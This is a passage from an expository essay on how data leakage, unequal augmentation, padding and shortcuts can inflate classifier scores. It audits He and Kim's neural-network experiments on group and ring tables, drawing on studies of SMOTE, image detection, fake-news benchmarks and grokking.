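He and Kim compare their permuted copies to SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, a common method for enlarging a rare class. The comparison is loose. SMOTE takes an example x from the rare class, picks one of its nearest neighbours x′ in that class, and creates a new example on the line between them, x + u(x′ − x), with u chosen at random between 0 and 1. Doing this to two Latin squares would usually give fractional entries, so the result would not be a Latin square. But SMOTE leaks in much the same way as permutation if it is applied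 before the split, because a synthetic training example may lie very close to a real test example, or the other way round.

This mistake affected a line of medical research. In 2008, researchers published electrical recordings of the uterus from 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Many later studies reported almost perfect prediction from these recordings. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues suspected that eleven of these studies had oversampled before splitting the data, and rebuilt their methods in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020). They came within five percentage points of every reported score when they oversampled before the split, but the scores fell sharply when they oversampled after it.

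The table shows five of the eleven. The scores are AUC, the probability (in per cent) that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.

| Classifier | Reported | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Oversampling after the split | No oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 99.44 | 99.28 | 62.36 | 57.51 |
| Support vector machine | 99.0 | 99.13 | 54.28 | 50.81 |
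| AdaBoost | 98.6 | 96.13 | 57.43 | 46.38 |
| Neural network | 94.0 | 95.63 | 50.74 | 49.10 |
| Random forest | 94.0 | 96.40 | 46.97 | 43.78 |

The rebuilt versions could differ from the originals in details that the published descriptions left out. Vandewiele and colleagues filled these gaps as optimistically as they could, so the gaps are unlikely to explain a drop of 30 points or more. In all eleven cases, oversampling after the split gave a higher AUC than no oversampling, which suggests that the problem was oversampling before the split rather than oversampling itself.

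In their cleanest demonstration, they drew 10,000 random points in five dimensions and labelled a random tenth of them positive, so there was nothing to learn. A classifier tested on held-out points scored an AUC of 0.49 without SMOTE and 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split, but 0.95 when they applied it before the split, which can only have come from leakage.

The effect seems to require creating new examples. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) audited a dataset on customers who cancel their phone contracts. It kept the faulty order of steps but replaced SMOTE with class weighting, which counts errors on the rare class more heavily and creates no new examples. It found the inflation only with SMOTE.

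### Permuted optimisation problems

A closer parallel to the Cayley tables comes from mixed-integer programming. A mixed-integer program is a problem of minimising a quantity under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. The software that solves these problems has many settings, and the best choice varies from problem to problem. In *BenLOC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a good setting for each problem in MIPLIB 2017, a varied public collection, and enlarged the data with ten permutations of each problem.

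Permuting a problem reorders its constraints and variables. This doesn't change the mathematics, but it can greatly change the solving time, so the best setting may differ between copies. These copies therefore need not share the same label, unlike copies of a Cayley table. They still agree exactly on many of the models' inputs, such as the number of constraints.

The experiment compared two ways of splitting the permuted data, with ten random splits for each. A split by instance kept all copies of a problem on the same side of the split, while a split by permutation assigned each copy separately. The score was the reduction in solving time compared with the single setting that worked best on average.

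| Method | Time saved, split by instance | Time saved, split by permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86% | 9.58% |
| Support vector machine | 0.67% | 9.18% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.27% | 4.13% |
| Random forest | 2.49% | 4.34% |

The split by permutation also changes which methods rank highest. Of the ten methods in the full comparison, nearest neighbours and the support vector machine came first and second under the split by permutation, but only seventh and ninth under the split by instance. A researcher who used the leaky split to choose a method would have picked one of the worse ones.

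Leakage does not explain all of the difference, however, because the two sets of test problems also differed in how much could be saved. A perfect predictor, which always chose the best setting, would have saved 10.3% under the split by instance and 21.0% under the split by permutation. As a share of these limits (own calculation), the saving rose from 8% to 46% for nearest neighbours and from 7% to 44% for the support vector machine, but fell from 24% to 21% for the random forest. The random forest's apparent gain may therefore owe nothing to leakage, while the other two methods' gains are hard to explain without it.

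Nearest neighbours is the method most like a lookup, since it copies the answer from the training examples closest to the test example. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found a similar pattern in 2,047 tabular datasets. When copies of test rows made up 10% of the data, the effect on AUC was weakest for naive Bayes, which keeps only summary statistics for each class. The effect was larger for, in increasing order, logistic regression, boosted trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and single decision trees. By contrast, computing the scale of the inputs from the whole dataset before splitting, a mistake textbooks often warn about, changed the AUC by at most 0.005.

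Leakage is a more serious possibility for He and Kim's result than it would be for a simple linear model, because their combined classifier included the methods that gained most from copies in these two studies. But their inputs were the raw entries of the tables, and two copies of a group with the same row order agree on average in only 8 of 64 cells, no more than two unrelated squares do. A nearest-neighbour method would have to rely on the few copies that happen to have several columns in the same place. Testing the trained classifier on copies of the five groups with new row and column orders would show how much of the φ of 0.914 depended on such matches.

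## How augmentation and padding can reveal the label

Splitting by object prevents leakage because it keeps related examples from appearing in both the training and test sets. It doesn't remove differences in how the experimenter prepared the classes. These differences can leave a mark on every example of a class, including the test examples, which went through the same steps. A classifier that detects the mark can score well even on objects it never saw in training.

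### Copies for one class only

Suppose an experimenter trains a network to tell group tables from non-group Latin squares of size eight. The non-group squares come from a catalogue that lists each with its first row and first column in order, and the experimenter shuffles the rows and columns of the group tables. The shuffling reveals the label, because a shuffled table hardly ever has its first row and column in order. A network could therefore classify almost every table correctly by checking only that order. Testing on groups withheld from training doesn't expose this shortcut, because the experimenter shuffles their tables too.

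He and Kim also augmented only one class, shuffling the group tables but not the random squares. This does less harm than in the catalogue example, because every order of the rows and columns is already equally likely in a truly random Latin square, so shuffling would not change the distribution. But this assumes that the software draws the squares truly at random. Shuffling both classes would have removed any difference in ordering, with no drawback.

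Preparing real and generated images differently is a known problem in detecting AI-generated images. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes datasets in which every real photograph is a JPEG file, while the generated images are in a lossless format. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint regular marks, so a detector can rely on those marks instead of signs of generation. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on one such dataset, GenImage, learned from differences in compression and image size. Removing both differences made the detectors much more robust to compression and changed how well they worked across image generators.

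In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of such a mark. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then recompressed each training photograph, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. Even at p = 1, the setting only narrows down the class, since about 45 classes share each one. As p rose, the network's accuracy rose on held-out photographs prepared in the same way but fell on the original test photographs, slightly at first and then substantially.

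### More copies for the rarer class

Experimenters often augment both classes but make more copies of the rarer one. With 100 scans that show a disease and 1,000 that don't, adding 19 slightly rotated copies of each diseased scan and one of each healthy scan gives 2,000 images per class. Rotating an image by a few degrees blurs it a little, because the software has to interpolate between pixels. As a result, 95% of the diseased images are blurred, compared with 50% of the healthy ones. The rule "blurred means diseased" correctly classifies 1,900 diseased and 1,000 healthy images out of 4,000, or 72.5%, without using any information about the disease. Splitting the data by patient leaves that figure unchanged. On unaugmented test scans, the rule would call every patient healthy.

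### Padding and the simple groups

He and Kim's second experiment on groups combines unequal copying with padding. The task was to recognise simple groups. A normal subgroup is a group inside another group that the containing group can be divided by to give a group. A group is simple if its only normal subgroups are itself and the one-element group. Every group of prime size is simple, because the size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group.

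There are 602 groups of size 70 or less. The classifier needed inputs of one size, so He and Kim placed each table in the top left corner of a 70 by 70 grid and filled the rest with zeros. The zeros show how large the table is. Only 20 of the 602 groups are simple, namely the 19 groups of prime size and A₅, the group of even rearrangements of five objects, which has size 60. To balance the classes, He and Kim made 20 × 20 = 400 copies of each simple group's table and 5 × 5 = 25 of each other table:

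- simple: 20 × 400 = 8,000 tables,
- not simple: 582 × 25 = 14,550 tables.

Now take the rule "prime size means simple". It is wrong only on the 400 copies of A₅, so on the whole dataset

accuracy = 22,150 / 22,550 = 98.2%,

φ = (7,600 × 14,550 − 0 × 400) / √(7,600 × 8,000 × 14,550 × 14,950) = 0.96.

He and Kim report an accuracy of 98.36% and φ = 0.96, and conclude that the classifier has "learnt" which tables belong to simple groups.

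The agreement in φ adds almost nothing to the agreement in accuracy, because with these class sizes an accuracy of 98.36% gives a φ of 0.964 or 0.965 however the mistakes are divided between the classes. A comparison with the best rule that uses size alone is more informative. Of the 13 groups of size 60, A₅ has 400 copies and the other twelve have 300 between them, so the best rule labels every group of size 60 "simple" and makes 300 mistakes in total. The scores of the rules below are original calculations.

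| | 100 copies of every group | 400 copies of simple groups, 25 of others |
|---|---|---|
| Always "not simple" | 96.7%, φ = 0 | 64.5%, φ = 0 |
| "Prime size means simple" | 99.8%, φ = 0.97 | 98.2%, φ = 0.96 |
| Best rule using size alone | 99.8%, φ = 0.97 | 98.7%, φ = 0.97 |
| He and Kim's classifier | 98.77%, φ = 0.76 | 98.36%, φ = 0.96 |

So a classifier could get the balanced result without looking at the contents of a table. The result is consistent with the shortcut but doesn't prove that the classifier used it. The classifier could have recognised copies instead, since the 5,000 training tables included about 89 copies of each simple group.

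The unbalanced run, in the middle column, counts against a clean use of size. The size was just as visible there, and the prime-size rule would have made about one seventh as many mistakes as the classifier did. One possible reason is that the training set held only about eight copies of each simple group, perhaps too few for picking out 19 separate sizes. (The two published figures for this run don't quite fit together. With 2,000 simple tables among 60,200, an accuracy of 98.77% implies a φ of at least 0.79.)

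The prime-size rule is also not entirely a shortcut, because it rests on a theorem. But a classifier could get the same score by memorizing a list of 19 sizes. Splitting the data by object would help tell the two apart. Each prime size has only one group, so withholding that group also withholds its size, and a list learned from the other groups would not include it. He and Kim used only random splits for this task.

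### A counter in every copy

Augmentation can also reveal when the program made each copy. In another run with tables of size twelve, He and Kim tried to make the rearrangements less visible by raising all the entries by 1 with each new copy, so that the first copy used the numbers 1 to 12, the second 2 to 13, and so on up to about 25,000. Adding a constant only renames the symbols, so it preserves the label, but the smallest entry of each table shows its place in the sequence. He and Kim don't say how the count ran. If the program made all the group tables first and kept counting through the others, a single threshold would separate the classes. If it restarted the count but made more copies for one class, the highest numbers would all belong to that class.

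The classifier evidently found no clean threshold, since its accuracy was 69.04%, with φ = 0.21. If the two classes were the same size, that accuracy would give a φ of at least 0.38. A φ as low as 0.21 is possible only if the larger class made up at least about 66% of the test set (own calculation), so always choosing that class would have been nearly as accurate.

The earlier run with size twelve had reached 94.98% and φ = 0.90. He and Kim attributed the drop to the huge variation in the entries, but they had also changed the negative examples from 20,000 different random squares to shuffled copies of one non-group square. The shift itself could have hurt performance in two ways. First, the entries within a table differ by at most 11, which is tiny beside differences of thousands between tables. Second, two group tables with different shifts can't share a column, so a classifier that had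 relied on recognising columns from its training set would have lost that advantage.

Four runs would separate the effect of changing the negatives from the effect of the shift. They would use ordinary and shifted entries, each once with random squares as the negatives and once with copies of one square. A fifth run could rename the symbols at random within 1 to 12 for each copy, which would break up the shared columns without making the numbers larger. The same doubt applies to He and Kim's attempt to recognise whether two tables belong to the same group. They shifted the entries there too, and the score of 49.12% led them to suggest that the problem is not learnable.

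### When an augmentation can hide a difference

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give a condition for when augmentation hides a difference between two classes. A generative adversarial network has a discriminator, which is a classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones, and a generator, which is trained to produce images that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. If only the real images are augmented, for instance with noise, the generator learns to produce noisy images. Karras and colleagues call this leaking, which is different from leakage across a split. They avoid it by augmenting the real and generated images alike, provided the augmentation is of a suitable kind.

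Write P for the distribution of real images, Q for that of generated ones, and T for the effect of the augmentation on a distribution. The augmentation is non-leaking if T is invertible, which means that

TP = TQ only if P = Q.

An augmentation can be invertible in this sense even if no one can undo it on a single image. Replacing 90% of the images with black ones is invertible, because the remaining 10% still show what the original distribution was. Turning every image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° with equal probability is not, because if the real images are all upright and the generated ones all upside down, a quarter of each set ends up facing each way and orientation no longer distinguishes them.

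Skipping the rotation some of the time restores the information about which way is up. If the program applies the random turn with probability 0.8, 40% of the real images end up upright and 20% face each of the other ways. If the generator produces upside-down images, 40% of those end up upside down instead. Any probability below 1 is enough in theory, but Karras and colleagues found that the generated images always faced the right way when the probability was below about 0.85, and they advise staying below 0.8.

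The same reasoning applies to any two classes. Identical processing can't create a difference between them, because P = Q implies TP = TQ. An invertible augmentation can't hide an existing difference, even one that reveals the label and that the experimenter wants to remove. To remove the ordered first row of standard group tables, the program therefore has to shuffle every table, with all orders equally likely, which is the opposite of what Karras and colleagues recommend. If it shuffled only 80% of the tables, a fifth of the group tables would keep their first row and column in order, and a classifier could label those with near certainty.

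### Whether augmentation removes image shortcuts

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in photographs, so researchers apply general-purpose augmentations and see which shortcuts remain. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for shortcuts among an image's frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high ones for fine texture. For each of ten classes, the team found the 5% of frequencies whose removal most reduced the network's performance, then deleted all the others from every test image. If the network still recognises the class, and also assigns many images of other classes to it, those frequencies serve as a shortcut.

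They trained the same type of network with three augmentation methods. AutoAugment and AugMix combine standard distortions, while stylised training replaces the images' textures with those of paintings. The first number in each cell is the share of the class's own filtered images that the network recognised. The second is the share of other classes' filtered images that it wrongly assigned to the class.

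| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Accuracy on full images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 80%, 12% | 54%, 19% | 80%, 4% | 92.0% |
| AutoAugment | 26%, 1% | 18%, 6% | 22%, 1% | 86.2% |
| AugMix | 16%, 1% | 88%, 24% | 34%, 3% | 90.4% |
| Stylised images | 6%, 0% | 6%, 6% | 98%, 55% | 91.6% |

AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Stylised training nearly removed both but created a strong shortcut for Siamese cats. These changes were not visible in the accuracy on full images, where the network trained on stylised images came within half a point of the one trained without any of the three methods.

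Some of the shortcuts that seemed to have been removed may still have been there, because the search tested one frequency at a time and could have missed them. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for combinations of frequencies. Using the same ten classes and the same type of network, they found strong shortcuts for six classes, compared with two for the older method. The network recognised 88% of airliner images from the new set of frequencies, compared with 8% from the set found by the older method. They also found frequency shortcuts in all four of the networks they tested on the full ImageNet. These shortcuts mostly corresponded to textures, and they helped on new test sets that preserved texture but not on drawings and paintings.

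Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset with two known shortcuts. Each picture shows an urban or country type of car against a background and next to another object. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the same correlations. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background didn't match the car, and by 11.2 points when only the object didn't. CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels, reduced the drop for mismatched objects to 4.8 points but increased the drop for mismatched backgrounds to 45.0. The network probably relied more on the background because a pasted patch often contains only background and still contributes to the label. Accuracy on pictures with the training correlations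 was 96.6%, one point lower than with ordinary training.

Their evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training with altered textures, the gain was 36 points, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues count as a stronger reliance on the watermark. But the test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures. Adding watermarks to random training pictures, which targets the shortcut directly, reduced the gain to 14 points.

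Stojnić and colleagues see a contradiction between these results and their own. Blurring images, changing their colours and converting them to grey during training made their network less sensitive to both JPEG settings and camera type. In already trained networks, a correction aimed only at JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to other kinds of processing. The two findings may be compatible. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in fine pixel detail, so one measure can weaken them all. Backgrounds and neighbouring objects are separate parts of a picture, so making one less useful can make the network depend more on the other.

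### An audit before training

An experimenter can look for these faults before training anything. The first step is to put all classes through the same program, with the same settings, padding and number of copies per object. This can't erase differences in how the data was processed earlier. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on generated images, all compressed with the same JPEG setting, and these networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces of processing from its training photographs. When sources may have been processed differently, it helps to report scores for each kind of source separately, as *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* does for compressed and uncompressed photographs.

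Next, the experimenter should confirm that the transformation preserves the label. For group tables, a program can run the exact associativity check on a sample of the transformed copies. Whether the label is preserved depends on how it is worded. Shuffling rows and columns independently preserves the label "this is the table of a commutative group" but not "this table is symmetric about its diagonal", even though the two labels agree for tables in standard form.

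The last step is to try to predict the label from size, padding and copy count alone, which is a simple partial-input baseline. On He and Kim's balanced data, size predicts the label with 98.7% accuracy. Copy count predicts it with 100% accuracy, because each simple group has 400 copies and each non-simple group has 25. A classifier doesn't see the copy count directly, so that result indicates a problem with the dataset but doesn't show what the classifier did.

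Equal copying would remove the second giveaway, but no choice of padding would remove the first. Size 60 is the only size up to 70 with both simple and non-simple groups, so a fair test would have to compare A₅ with the other twelve groups of that size. Because A₅ is the only simple group of size 60, a split by object could not put one such group in training and another in the test set. The next size with both kinds is 168.

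## What accuracy at different training fractions shows

A classifier that scores well after training on 5% of a dataset seems to have learned more than one that needs 90%. A learning curve shows how the score changes with the training fraction γ. At each γ, He and Kim average the held-out score L(γ), which can be the accuracy or φ, over repeated random splits and show the standard deviation as an error bar. Their curve for size eight runs from 500 to 6,000 training tables in steps of 500, with ten splits at each step.

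Accuracy and φ can give quite different curves, especially at small training fractions. Bao and colleagues plotted both for a yes-or-no property of 7,890 geometric spaces used in string theory. Because one class was much larger than the other, accuracy started far above φ. Even with about half the data used for training, accuracy was 97% and φ was 0.87.

Held-out accuracy can rise early because the classifier found a rule, because it found a shortcut, or because the held-out examples are copies of training examples. The usual inference is that it found a rule, since it saw too few examples to have memorised the rest. He and Kim reason this way about simple groups. They write that after seeing about 10% of the data, the classifier had "seemingly learnt the correct pattern" and could predict the other 90%.

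### Curves for lookup, shortcuts and rules

If a classifier looks up copies, its curve follows the chance that a held-out example has a usable copy in the training set. For the group tables of size eight, that chance is easy to calculate. The column-storing program described earlier recognises a held-out table if the training set contains at least one of its 39 siblings, the copies of the same group with the same row order. The probability of this is

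c = 1 − (1 − γ)³⁹.

The program accepts almost no random squares, and the dataset has 8 group tables for every 15 random squares, so its score is φ = √(15c / (23 − 8c)). These are original calculations:

| Training tables (of 23,000) | γ | Held-out group tables with a sibling in training | φ of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2% | 58% | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 82% | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 8.7% | 97% | 0.98 |
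| 5,000 | 21.7% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

In He and Kim's curve, accuracy nears 1 when about a quarter of the data is used for training. The lookup program reaches that accuracy with less than a tenth, so their curve is not evidence against lookup. A less efficient lookup, which recognises a table only when several siblings have columns in the same places, would improve more slowly and could produce a curve like theirs.

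When a classifier learns a shortcut, its held-out accuracy rises once the training set is large enough for it to find the shortcut, then levels off at the shortcut's own accuracy on that dataset. Learning the correct rule gives a curve of the same shape that levels off at 100%. The two curves are easy to tell apart if the shortcut is right only 80% of the time. But the equal-cycles rule would level off at about 99.8% on He and Kim's data, and a few other mistakes by the classifier would hide the difference.

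How early accuracy rises depends on how easily the learner finds the rule. Under Yang and colleagues' bound for the shortest-rule learner, with δ = 0.05, a 50-bit rule has a guaranteed error below 8% after 500 examples, while a 500-bit rule needs about 4,600 examples for the same guarantee. An early rise therefore suggests that the classifier found something simple, which may or may not be the intended rule.

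### Early success as a warning

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, treats success from very few examples as a reason to distrust the benchmark. Verma audits a popular collection of 21,417 real news articles and 23,481 fake ones. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers often score above 98% on this collection, although judging whether a news story is true generally takes evidence from outside the text.

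Verma used simple linear classifiers that weigh words and word pairs, and first removed three giveaways:

- the subject field, whose values never overlap between the two classes;
- the agency's name, which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones;
- duplicates, which would have put 19.4% of the test articles in the training set word for word.

The scores are F₁, which combines the share of "fake" answers that are right with the share of fake articles found. A classifier that read only the subject field scored a perfect 1.000. With all the giveaways removed, a classifier trained on all 27,177 articles still scored 0.981. Trained on 543 articles (2%), it scored 0.933. Trained on 135, it scored 0.680, not far above the 0.63 from always answering "fake" (own calculation).

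Verma argues that accuracy doesn't typically level off after a few hundred examples on tasks that require genuine inference. This is a rule of thumb, and accuracy could level off that early on many tasks with simple but genuine rules. The other results make Verma's case much stronger. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words, the classifier still scored 0.926, so the signal was spread across the whole writing style. On LIAR, an independent set of short political claims, the classifiers had AUCs of 54 to 57 (guessing gives 50), and none was as accurate as always answering "real". LIAR's claims average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the failure.

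A more powerful model didn't generalize better to new subjects. DistilBERT, a small Transformer already trained on general text, scored 0.999 on a random split. Verma then trained on articles with some subject labels and tested on articles with others. The best linear classifier's F₁ fell from 0.991 to 0.807, and DistilBERT's fell to 0.259. Much of the drop came from the smaller share of fake articles in the new test set. With the original share restored, the linear classifier scored 0.943 and DistilBERT scored 0.689. DistilBERT still scored 0.9995 on held-out articles with the training subjects, so that test didn't reveal its weakness on new ones.

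Whether high accuracy from little training data points to a shortcut depends on what the task requires. A few hundred news articles don't contain the facts needed to check thousands of others, so a classifier that does well after training on them must be using something else, such as style. A Cayley table contains everything needed to check associativity, and the rule takes one line to write down. A classifier could in principle learn it from few tables, so doing so well with little data isn't suspicious in itself. It would be evidence of learned structure if the test tables had no copies in training and the known shortcuts did much worse with the same training set.

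### Filling in a group's table

Lookup is easier to rule out when a network has to complete a single table. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must output their product, so each example is one cell of the table. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on a random share of the cells and tested them on the rest. Each element was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had to learn its properties from the training cells.

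For a commutative operation such as addition, a network could copy the answer to a + b from b + a. The training set contains b + a with probability γ, so this lookup would give a held-out accuracy of roughly L(γ) = γ. It can't produce a score near 100% from half the table, and it doesn't work for division, where a/b and b/a usually differ.

Power and colleagues' networks reached high held-out accuracy, sometimes after a long delay. One network, trained on half the table for division modulo 97, got nearly all the training cells right within 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy barely rose until 100,000 steps and neared 100% only after almost a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". An experimenter who stopped at 50,000 steps would have concluded that half the table was not enough to generalise from.

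The delay grows quickly as the training fraction falls. For S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50% when the fraction was near 25 to 30%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would take five to eight times as long. Training with weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero, required less than half as much data as most other changes to the training method. With the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allotted time, even when trained on 95% of the table.

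A lack of information doesn't explain the slow learning of S₅, because the training data determine nearly all the missing entries for anyone who knows that the table belongs to a group. The network was not given that fact. By the quadrangle criterion, a missing entry in a group table follows from seven known ones: three corners of one quadrangle and all four of a matching one. With a quarter of the S₅ table known, each missing entry can be derived in about 119³ × 0.25⁷ ≈ 100 ways (own calculation). With 15% known, there are still about three ways.

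When a network gets every cell right, the result is stronger than a perfect score on Latin squares would be. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on a random 40% of the S₅ table and leaves the other 8,640 cells for testing. Together, the training and test cells are all 14,400 possible inputs, so perfect scores on both would show that the network is correct everywhere. Any rule it had learned would then give the same answers as the right one. The paper also says the network can generalise only by learning the composition rule. That is true of its answers for S₅, but a perfect score doesn't show how the network computes them. Finding that out requires a search for circuits inside the network. A perfect score on S₅ also doesn't show anything about other groups.

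### The critical fraction

Several later papers try to predict the training fraction at which generalisation begins. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses two-layer networks learning the operation table of a group with M elements. For commutative groups, about M log M random cells are enough for the features that generalise to remain stable during training. The table has M² cells, so the critical fraction scales as (log M)/M. Between M = 23 and M = 127, for example, it should fall by a factor of about 3.6 (own calculation). Tian's experiments with modular addition follow this trend closely. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it predicts how the fraction changes with M but not its value for a given group.

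*Open Problem* (2026) asks whether a method that favours simple solutions can recover the whole table of a group with n elements exactly from on the order of n log n random entries. For S₅ that would be roughly 570 entries, or 4% of the table, if the constant were 1. Nobody has proved that this many is enough, and standard theorems about completing tables give bounds above n², which is more entries than the table contains.

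The critical fraction also depends on how the network is trained. With 20% of the table for addition modulo 127, Tian's network found a solution that generalises at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a race between memorisation and generalisation, whose speeds depend on the sizes of the model and dataset. More data doesn't always make generalisation faster, according to *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), which distinguishes the smallest dataset that permits generalisation from the one that gives it fastest. Accuracy measured after a fixed number of training steps could therefore dip as the training fraction grows, even if the network would eventually learn the rule at every fraction tested.

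A network that has not generalised by the end of a training run may still do so with more training. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports that weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalisation however long training lasts, but its runs stopped at 150,000 steps. Power and colleagues' network for division had no weight decay, and most of its improvement came after 100,000 steps. The two setups may differ in other ways, but the safer conclusion from Kataria's runs is that low weight decay suppressed generalisation within 150,000 steps.

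Held-out accuracy can depend more on which cells are missing from the training data than on how many. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) studied addition modulo 61 with a kernel machine, which predicts from a learned measure of similarity between examples. Trained on a random half of the addition table, it got every held-out cell right. When it was trained on about 98% of the table, everything except the 61 cells of the form a + a, it got none of the missing cells right. Moving one random training cell to the test set raised held-out accuracy to 98%.

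In the failing split, whenever the training set contained (a, b), it also contained (b, a). Removing one cell broke this symmetry, but removing cells in mirror pairs preserved it, and accuracy stayed near zero however many pairs were removed. A program that had learned to add would fill in the diagonal whether or not the training set was symmetrical, so the kernel machine had learned something else from the symmetrical set. An ordinary learning curve wouldn't reveal this failure because random splits are almost never symmetrical. The experiment used only kernel machines, so it doesn't show that neural networks fail on the same splits.

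### Counting objects and plotting the shortcut

When data contain many copies of each object, it is more useful to plot accuracy on new objects against the number of objects in the training set. He and Kim's runs with withheld groups give a few points on this curve. The classifier accepted about half of the withheld tables after training on two groups, and about three quarters after training on three. Accuracy on this curve is still well below 100%, whereas it is almost 100% on the curve that counts copies.

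There are 30 ways to choose between one and four of the five groups for training. He and Kim report that each training run took seconds to minutes on a laptop, so running all 30 would take little computing time. The number of training tables should stay the same, because otherwise the curve of accuracy against number of training groups would mix the effect of more groups with that of more tables. The plot also needs a second line showing the share of non-group squares the network accepts. There are 14 groups of size 16, so using that size would allow a longer curve.

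The other improvement is to train a model that can use only the suspected shortcut and plot its accuracy curve beside the network's. Verma's subject-only classifier is one such model, and the audit recommends reporting its score together with the score from 1 to 2% of the training data. If the network does no better than the shortcut-only model at any fraction, its accuracy is no evidence that it learned more than the shortcut. If it does better, something else must be contributing, though that could be another shortcut.

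He and Kim's learning curve for simple groups shows how much this comparison can change. It covers training fractions from 5% to 20% and approaches complete agreement at 20%. But even at 5%, the training set contains about 20 copies of each simple group. A program that only remembers which table sizes were labelled "simple" would therefore score between 98 and 99% at every fraction on the curve (own calculation). The classifier did not beat that score even with 5,000 training tables.

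## Tests on families, sizes and sources left out of training

A withheld-family test keeps a whole class of objects, sizes or sources out of training. In that class, the structure must still determine the label, but the suspected shortcut must no longer predict it.

Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer on a share b of the withheld examples. A network that relies only on the shortcut then scores b, so the test can expose it only if b is well below 100%. An experimenter can often work out b before training, but only for a particular shortcut. Withholding objects is enough to test whether the network just recognises copies of training objects, but testing whether it relies on size requires withheld objects whose sizes would mislead it. The withheld groups of size eight were a good choice for testing the first shortcut, but they could not expose the equal-cycles rule, for which b is 100%.

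In natural language inference, a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the influential *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started from the hypothesis that networks did this using three rough rules about word overlap and sentence structure. Under one rule, a sentence follows from another that contains all its words, so "the cat chased the dog" would wrongly follow from "the dog chased the cat". The researchers built a test set, HANS, with many examples on which the rules fail. BERT, then a leading language model, was trained on MNLI, a standard collection for the task, and did very poorly on HANS.

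### Unseen rings

A ring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that behave much like those of whole numbers, and each operation has its own table. He and Kim made copies of rings by shuffling the rows and columns of these tables. The classifier had to tell whether an addition table and a multiplication table came from the same copy, with the same row order and column order, or from different copies.

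One experiment trained a classifier on one ring of each size from two to eight and tested it on one ring of size nine and one of size ten. The accuracy was 80.40%, with φ = 0.652. The paper concluded that the classifier was "genuinely learning" how the two tables match, and therefore the definition of a ring.

The result is better than guessing. He and Kim don't give the class sizes, but the two scores are compatible only if the larger class made up at most about 73% of the test set and more than 90% of the mistakes fell on one class (own calculation). However, the test covers only two rings, and the score has no error bar. The classifier could have been right on every pair from one ring and on about 61% of those from the other.

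A much simpler rule than the definition of a ring would do better. Zero times anything is zero, so the multiplication table has one row and one column of zeros. In a correct pair, the cell where they cross must hold 0 + 0 = 0 in the addition table. Here is a correct pair for the ring of size three, with the first two rows exchanged in both tables:

```
multiplication    addition
0 1 2             1 2 0
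0 0 0             0 1 2
0 2 1             2 0 1
```

The zeros cross in the second row and first column, where the addition table has a 0. In a random incorrect pair from a ring of size n, that cell holds a 0 with probability 1/n. The rule therefore accepts every correct pair from the two withheld rings and only about a tenth of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect pairs, its accuracy would be about 95%, with φ = 0.90 (own calculation). The rule does not check whether multiplication distributes over addition, the property that connects the two operations.

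Changing the incorrect pairs would expose this rule. If the experimenter kept zero's row and column in the same place in both tables and shuffled only the others, the rule would accept every incorrect pair. Withholding more rings would not expose it, because it holds in all of them.

A low score on these rings would also have been hard to interpret. He and Kim padded the smaller tables to ten by ten, so the last two rows and columns were blank in every training example, and the numbers for the ninth and tenth elements never appeared. A classifier that works on raw cells cannot learn what those cells mean. Withholding a middle size, such as six, would avoid most of this problem. Nine runs, each leaving out a different ring, would also show how much the score depends on which ring is withheld.

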